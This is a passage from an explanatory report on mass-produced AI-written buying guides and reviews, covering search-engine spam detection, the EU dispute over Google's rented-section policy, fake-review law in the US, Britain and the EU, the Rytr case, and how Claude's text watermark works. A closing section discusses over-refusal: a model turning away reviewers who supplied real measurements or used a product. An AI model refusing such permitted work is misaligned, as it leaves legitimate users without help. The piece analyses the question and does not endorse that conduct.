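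The cases also can't isolate the effect of AI text, because every site had other serious problems. Gabe had seen sites like the Amazon one fall during the Panda updates of 2011 to 2014, when people or simple scripts made them. The number of lost queries doesn't show how many visitors a site lost, because some queries bring thousands and others bring none.

### Catching spammers in groups

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a Google research paper by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes another way to find mass-produced AI content. It covers online video, and Google hasn't said that it uses the method on web pages. The paper starts from the problem that AI can make every copy of a video slightly different. Each copy may look acceptable, and software that searches for exact duplicates won't find any.

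Their system looks for groups of accounts instead. One part uses technical traces and patterns of behaviour to find accounts that the same person or script probably controls. Another checks what the accounts publish for repetitive stories and unusually fast uploading, then turns the evidence into a short text summary. A version of Google's Gemini model, adapted to recognise current kinds of spam, uses this summary to classify the channel. The system removes clear cases automatically and sends ambiguous ones to people.

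The researchers report precision, the share of the system's spam verdicts that were correct, and recall, the share of all spam that it caught.

| Type of AI-generated video | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | 95% | 83% |
| Sexual material | 95% | 68% |

At 95% precision, one spam verdict in 20 is wrong. The paper also reports that Google overturned fewer than 1% of decisions. Both figures could be right, because the system mainly acts against groups of channels and some of the wrong verdicts concern isolated ones. But some owners of wrongly removed channels probably never appeal, so the overturn rate may understate the error rate.

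A major video platform used the system to remove 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months, according to the abstract on Google's research site (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026). The paper itself doesn't give the number of channels removed. The groups averaged 2.6 channels each, so many must be very small. *The Synthetic Gap*, another Google paper, says that the signals used to detect coordination miss some cases and that human investigators can't keep up.

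Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* speculates that Google could apply similar methods to web text. These methods could find groups such as the 18 sites sharing one advertising account in He and Govindan's study. But a publisher who uses separate accounts would leave fewer traces, and a video platform has more information about its uploaders than a search engine has about website owners. Listicler was a single site, so Google would have had to notice the 600 similar pages that appeared on it at once.

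### Has it worked?

When Google announced the March 2024 changes, Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management, projected a 40% reduction in low-quality, unoriginal content in search results. In late April, Google reported a 45% reduction. The projection combined the new update with earlier work since 2022, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the 2024 policies alone.

Google didn't explain how it identified low-quality content or whether it weighted results by how many people saw them. A percentage reduction is also hard to interpret without a starting point. A 45% reduction would leave 11% of results bad if 20% had been bad before, but 1.1% if 2% had been. If Google relied on its human raters, the figure might not account for well-written reviews of products nobody had tested, because raters can't easily recognise those.

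Google could act against AI-written pages even before the new policy. In November 2023 a marketer, Jake Ward, boasted of an "SEO heist". He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed this brought in 3.6 million visits. By mid-December, according to figures Rijo cites, Causal's traffic had fallen to 190,000 visits, 69% below its early-October level of roughly 610,000. But Ward had publicised the scheme, so Google may have treated Causal differently from an obscure site.

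Some unedited AI text has benefited from Google's updates. SE Ranking's 20 test sites, for example, partly recovered after a spam update in August 2025. Affiliate spam also gradually returned between the updates that Bevendorff and colleagues tracked. Graphite's data suggest that Google filters out a lot of AI-written articles before they rank, but many still get through.

A bulk publisher can afford to lose its sites eventually if they make enough money first. Suppose it spends $C$ on a site that earns $m$ a month, and Google catches the site with probability $q$ each month. The site lasts $1/q$ months on average, so it makes money on average if

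$$\frac{m}{q} > C$$

If a site's 10,000 pages cost $2,000 and earn $500 a month, the monthly chance of being caught, $q$, must be above 25% to make the site unprofitable. Search engines would then have to catch such sites within four months on average. The 2026 spam updates began at intervals of three months and then two, so they could deter this kind of publisher if each one caught most of these sites. A site that an update misses has at least two more months to earn money.

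Catching sites faster usually means deciding on weaker evidence, which leads to more mistakes. A bulk publisher can replace a site for the price of a domain and some model output, but HouseFresh had years of testing behind it when it lost most of its search traffic during the March 2024 update, which Google says removed a lot of bad content. If the search consultant Barry Adams is right, the penalties for rented sections also hit reviewers who had used the products.

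Google doesn't publish how often it penalises legitimate sites by mistake. To estimate this, outside researchers would need a random sample of affected sites and a way to judge them without knowing which ones had fallen in the rankings. Complaints from publishers aren't enough, because spammers complain too.

### The dispute over rented sections in Europe

On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's site reputation abuse policy under the Digital Markets Act, which governs how the largest technology platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), the law requires Google to give publishers "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" conditions. The Commission said the policy seemed to interfere with a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money.

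The European Commission was concerned that Google demoted news sites for carrying content from commercial partners. According to Stanciuc, publishers argued that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews were a normal source of income, and that a manual action could remove such content from search almost overnight. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, wanted to make sure that publishers weren't losing important revenue "at a difficult time for the industry", according to SBC News' *Google hit with EU probe over suspected demoting of news sites* (2025). The Commission stressed that opening the case didn't mean Google had broken the law.

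Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, called the EU's investigation of the company's anti-spam policy misguided and said it risked harming millions of European users, Youboox reported. Google argued that the policy stops websites from paying to rank above competitors with better content. It also said that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied, according to TechCrunch's *EU launches antitrust probe into how Google's anti-spam policy affects publishers*.

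Both sides had reasonable arguments. An independent reviewer loses readers when a newspaper rents its reputation to a company that doesn't test the products it reviews. But a newspaper may work with an outside company to produce good reviews, and a manual action can wipe out the traffic to those reviews too. Google writes the rule and decides who has broken it, and publishers have few other ways to reach people who are searching.

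By May 2026 Google had offered to change the policy to avoid a fine, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). A breach of the Digital Markets Act can bring a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On 28 August, Google announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August these manual actions would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein).

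Google normally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site. In the European Economic Area, it can now drop that presumption for a rented section and gradually learn to rank the section separately. Casino pages hosted by a newspaper, for example, would then compete with other casino pages without help from the newspaper's ranking signals. The section doesn't lose those signals immediately, and Google says that separating a section doesn't in itself count against it.

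Separation is gentler than a manual action on sites that Google has misjudged, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a page's score is half its own quality and half that of its site, and the newspaper scores 0.9 out of 1. A bad rented page with a quality of 0.3 would score 0.6 as part of the newspaper's site and 0.3 on its own. A good review with a quality of 0.8 would fall only from 0.85 to 0.8. A manual action could keep searchers from seeing either page. Google's real scoring is far more complicated, but separation should also do the most damage there to pages that depend on their host's reputation.

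The new policy also gives publishers in the EEA faster and more detailed replies to reconsideration requests, and eligible sites can then take a dispute to mediation. Manual actions still apply elsewhere, so a page can now rank in Berlin but disappear from results in Boston (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*).

Google remains unhappy about the change. It said European searchers would no longer benefit from this spam protection, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). But in its announcement, Google said the new approach still lets it combat manipulation. The Commission says it will monitor whether the new policy complies with the law, Reuters reports.

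Researchers could now test who is right. Ireland is in the European Economic Area and Britain isn't, so researchers could run the same English-language product searches in both countries and have people judge the results without knowing which country they came from. If the Irish results fill up with rented casino and coupon pages, Google's warning was justified. If they contain more reviews by people who used the products, the old penalties were probably too broad.

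### Bing and Kagi

In its guidelines for site owners, Bing has long warned against automatically generated text and affiliate pages that add little of their own. In February 2026, both Google and Bing warned publishers not to prepare separate versions of their pages for AI crawlers, according to PPC Land. Microsoft says less than Google about its updates, so outsiders have to judge Bing mainly by its results. He and Govindan found many AI-dominant sites in Bing's results, but they didn't run the same searches on Google, so their study doesn't show which search engine filters AI text better.

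Kagi, a small search engine, charges a subscription and doesn't sell advertising, so it has a different incentive. Its users can block a site, or raise or lower its ranking, and Kagi groups listicles together so they take up less of the page. Blocking works well against a large content farm that keeps turning up, but less well against a publisher who buys a new domain every few months.

In November 2025 Kagi introduced SlopStop, which lets users report pages they think are AI-generated. Kagi checks the reports and, for all users, lowers the ranking of sites that publish mostly AI text. The system depends partly on people recognising AI writing, which most participants in the experiments on short reviews couldn't do. Kagi's subscribers may be better at it if many of them use language models every day.

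There doesn't seem to be an independent study of whether Kagi's product results are better. Even if they are, its filters may not be the only reason, since few publishers optimise for such a small search engine. Kagi also gets many of its results from larger search engines, so it inherits some of their mistakes as well as their spam filtering.

SlopStop also penalises text for being AI-written, which Google chose not to do. A site that uses a model to write up its own purifier measurements could therefore drop in Kagi's results without breaking Google's rules.

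## What do the law and AI developers require?

Publishing AI-written buying guides and earning commissions from them is generally legal in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Publishers risk breaking the law when they hide the commissions or claim tests that never happened. A page that compares headphones using the sellers' specifications and clearly discloses its affiliate links is probably lawful, even if it doesn't help readers. Adding "after two weeks of running, the ear cups still feel snug" could make it unlawful if nobody wore the headphones.

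### Commissions and claimed tests in American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against deceptive business practices. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how this applies to recommendations. In one example, a blogger writes independent reviews of coffee makers and earns a share of sales through affiliate links. The blogger has to disclose this arrangement clearly, because it could affect how much readers trust the reviews.

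FTC staff suggest disclosing affiliate links with wording such as "I get commissions for purchases made through links in this post." They also accept "paid link" right beside the link, but not "affiliate link" or "buy now", because readers may not realise from those phrases that the blogger earns money. A note at the bottom of the page is easy to miss.

A ranking that sellers have paid for is deceptive even if the site discloses that they pay it. The guides give the example of a headphone review site that takes manufacturers' money for higher positions. A ranking method that favours sellers because they have a relationship with the site is also misleading. Dawid.AI comes close to this by getting affiliate links first and then building lists around those products, although the example concerns the order of products, not which ones a site leaves out.

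Under the guides, an endorser who falsely claims to have used a product may be liable, and so may an agency that helps create an endorsement it should know is deceptive. If a page presents someone as an expert, that person must have the expertise and have examined the product as thoroughly as such an expert normally would. An invented outdoorsman with a computer-generated face would probably not meet that standard.

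The FTC's endorsement guides don't have the force of law, so the agency has to show that a practice was deceptive under the FTC Act. Its staff say they usually pursue advertisers and their agencies, though they might act against an individual who ignores warnings. A small affiliate blog is therefore an unlikely target.

### The American rule on fake reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) has the force of law. It took effect on 21 October 2024, after a Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers. Businesses may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. This applies whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

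The rule's definitions make it less clear whether it covers affiliate blogs. A "consumer review" has to appear on a site or section that collects customers' evaluations, such as Amazon's product pages, so a blog post usually isn't one. A "testimonial" is a promotional message that readers are likely to take as the experience of a consumer or well-known person who used the product. FTC staff say influencers can be liable if they lie about using a product, which suggests a blogger paid to invent an experience could be too. But the staff also say endorsements by businesses don't count as testimonials under the rule. Writing "I wore these for two weeks" under an invented name therefore seems riskier than falsely claiming "our lab tested 38 purifiers", although the lab claim could still break the general ban on deception.

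The rule covers false experiences but not insincere opinions. A publisher who calls mediocre headphones "the best" doesn't break it just by exaggerating.

Another provision prohibits a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives the example of trampoline sellers who ran supposedly unbiased trampoline-rating sites. A software company that ranks itself first on its own blog is less likely to violate this provision, as long as readers can see whose blog it is.

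The maximum civil penalty was still $53,088 per violation in August 2026, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). At the illustrative $4.80 per 1,000 visits, a page would need about 11 million visits to earn that much. If a publisher expects to make $50 from a fake testimonial, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum penalty would make it unprofitable on average. Courts can impose smaller penalties, and only for knowing violations. Readers can't sue under the rule.

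The FTC has brought few cases under its Consumer Reviews Rule so far. It sent ten warning letters in December 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted only one case up to then in which the FTC had alleged a violation. That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims. In 2026 the FTC and the Department of Justice also sought civil penalties from Premium Home Service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

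The case involving the most AI is against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on its website. According to Truth in Advertising, the complaint also describes more than 150 fake social media profiles that posted comments written with chatbots such as ChatGPT. The FTC says the company and its two principals agreed to pay $750,000, which also settled the claims about children's height. That is at most $250 per review if there were at least 3,000 reviews. None of these cases was about AI-written buying guides.

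### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It defines them as reviews that purport to reflect a person's genuine experience but don't. The definition doesn't require the review to appear on a site that collects customers' opinions, so it may cover an affiliate's invented test more easily than the American rule does. Sites that publish consumer reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide cases and impose fines without going to court.

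The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products, or commissioning others to submit them. A business that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to verify this. The directive also forbids hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation. National authorities enforce it, so the risk to a publisher varies by country.

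| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be liable | Businesses, paid endorsers and agencies | Traders, including sites that publish reviews and sellers of fake-review services | Traders and those acting for them |
| What readers must be told | That the publisher earns a commission, if they wouldn't expect it | That the content is commercial | That the content is commercial, if the context doesn't make it clear |
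| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per knowing violation of the 2024 rule | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher | Set by each country, but at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned for some cross-border cases |

The British regulator's best-known results on fake reviews are the commitments it secured from Google and Amazon in 2025, after investigations under older law. They cover how large platforms detect and remove fake customer reviews, not how bloggers write buying guides.

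### Does a toolmaker answer for its users?

Rytr sold an AI writing service with 43 functions, one of which generated testimonials and reviews. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC says that when a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review by a thrilled dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, though the user had supplied none of these details. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, including one who generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

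In September 2024, the FTC argued that Rytr's review generator gave users the means to deceive people. It also called the service unfair because fake reviews were likely to cause substantial harm that consumers couldn't avoid and that outweighed any benefit. The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case, according to the National Law Review. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that fake reviews persist because those responsible, including platforms that facilitate them, face too few consequences. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved a final order that banned it from offering a review generator.

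A year later the FTC cancelled that order. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who had voted against the case, was now chairman, and the White House had told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC says a supplier may be responsible for a customer's deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that the customer will use its product to deceive. The FTC found that the complaint hadn't established any of these. The complaint also didn't allege that anyone had published one of the reviews.

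That was a serious gap, since a review that stays on the user's computer misleads nobody. Other parts of the reasoning are weaker. Ferguson had compared Rytr to makers of pencils and printers, but pencils and printers don't invent details for a review, such as a dog's shinier coat. The FTC also said the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for the user to edit. The paragraph it cites mentions only that the tool quickly produces genuine-sounding reviews, and elsewhere the complaint says the tool has no significant legitimate use.

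Because of the decision, the FTC is unlikely to pursue the developer of a general chatbot merely because a customer could misuse it. A developer would face more legal risk if it knew that one account had generated 83,000 reviews and that they were appearing online. British law may be stricter, because it expressly bans offering services that facilitate fake reviews.

### The EU's marking duties

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains. This applies whether or not the output is deceptive. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and also affect businesses that use the tools, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Systems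 already on the market get a transition period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A publisher doesn't have to add the watermark, but it may have to tell readers that it used AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* treats disclosure as a separate legal question and advises companies to look closely at anything that touches on consumer safety, public health or finance. The EU AI Act requires disclosure for AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty probably doesn't cover a list of headphones, but it could cover an unreviewed article about a health risk.

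A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the marking and disclosure duties. About 190 organisations had signed it by mid-August, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

### How a text watermark works

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally uses a random number to choose among them. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words.

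In a simplified version, the model draws two candidate words according to their usual probabilities. The key gives each possible word a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone who doesn't have the key. The model picks the candidate with the higher score and settles ties at random. Someone with the key can later work out the scores of all the words in a text. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, but a watermarked word has an expected score of

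$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next word. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the expected score is 0.625. If only one word makes sense, such as "Mathematica" after "Newton's *Principia*", both candidates are the same and the expected score stays at 0.5. A list of product specifications therefore carries less of a watermark than three paragraphs on the importance of clean air.

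A detector needs enough words to tell this pattern from chance. If each of $n$ words has an expected score of 0.625, their average will typically be about $0.25\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above that of ordinary text. For 16 words that is one standard deviation, which ordinary text exceeds about one time in six. For 256 words it is four, which ordinary text exceeds about one time in 30,000. If editing removes half the signal, the 256 words reach only two, which ordinary text exceeds about one time in 44. The real system strengthens the signal by comparing more candidates for each word, but it still works better on long passages.

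Even a strong watermark signal shows only that Claude probably chose many of the words. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. It also can't show whether a person revised the text or whether anyone tested the product. If HouseFresh had Claude write up its smoke tests, the page could carry the same watermark as an invented review. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes a similar point in its title.

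The lack of a watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. The passage may be too short for a detectable mark, or another company's model may have written it using a different key. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that heavy rewriting can make the mark undetectable.

### What developers have deployed

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, in its own products and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes settings such as temperature, which a bulk publisher can easily do in a script. Google announced in 2024 that it was watermarking text in its Gemini app. In a test on live Gemini traffic, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about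 equally. Axios reports that OpenAI has outlined similar plans.

Shoppers can't check a review for Claude's watermark because Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers. Anyone can check an image for Claude's content credential, a signed note in the file's metadata, but taking a screenshot removes it.

Some marketers worried that Google would demote pages with Claude's watermark. Seer Interactive's *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content* argues that this is unlikely, because Google has had its own text watermark for two years and has never used it for ranking. Outsiders can't confirm that Google has never used it this way, but demoting pages for a watermark would contradict Google's policy of not penalising text merely because AI wrote it.

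### Three requests to an AI model

Developers also set rules for their customers, and these can forbid things that are legal. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits spam and fake reviews that deceive consumers. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit deceit, fraud and spam in general terms, which would cover most fake reviews. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 bans spam and deceptive practices, including attempts to deceive people by claiming that a person alone created AI-generated content. The policies don't set detailed rules for affiliate disclosures, so a hidden commission would fall under them mainly as a form of deception.

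Suppose a reviewer gives a model measurements of six air purifiers and asks for a comparison that discloses its affiliate links. All three policies appear to allow this. The model can't tell whether the measurements are real, which is the main argument for refusing, but a refusal would mostly hurt people who had done the tests, and someone who invents measurements is responsible for the lie. The model can reduce the risk by using only what the reviewer supplied and pointing out what is missing, such as noise levels.

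If a publisher asks a model for a first-person review of headphones that nobody has worn, to post on its blog, this breaks the policies and may break the law. The case for refusing is strong because the model would be making up the experience. Researchers also need fake reviews, as in the British experiment that tested whether people could recognise them, so there is reason to allow such requests for research or fiction, but not for publication as real advice. Refusing has a limited effect because the publisher can use a different model, but that doesn't make the review any less deceptive.

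Users often don't say whether anyone has worn the headphones. Refusing every such request would turn away customers who have used a product and only want help with the wording. The assistant could instead ask what they noticed, or leave gaps for them to fill in. A dishonest user could still lie, but would have to invent the details themselves.

A request for 1,000 near-identical posts is harder to judge because the number alone doesn't make the posts deceptive. A thousand copies of one list of purifiers, each with a different town in the title, would probably count as spam. But a developer that blocks every large request would also block a thousand descaling guides based on the machines' manuals.

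A single request may not show that a model is being used to write in bulk. Yesilyurt's script requested 60,000 pages one at a time, and each request would have looked harmless. The developer could have noticed the pattern in the account's activity, but an online shop generating descriptions of its whole stock might look much the same. To tell them apart, the developer might have to read samples of the text, which raises privacy concerns for customers who have done nothing wrong. The developer also can't monitor publishers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.
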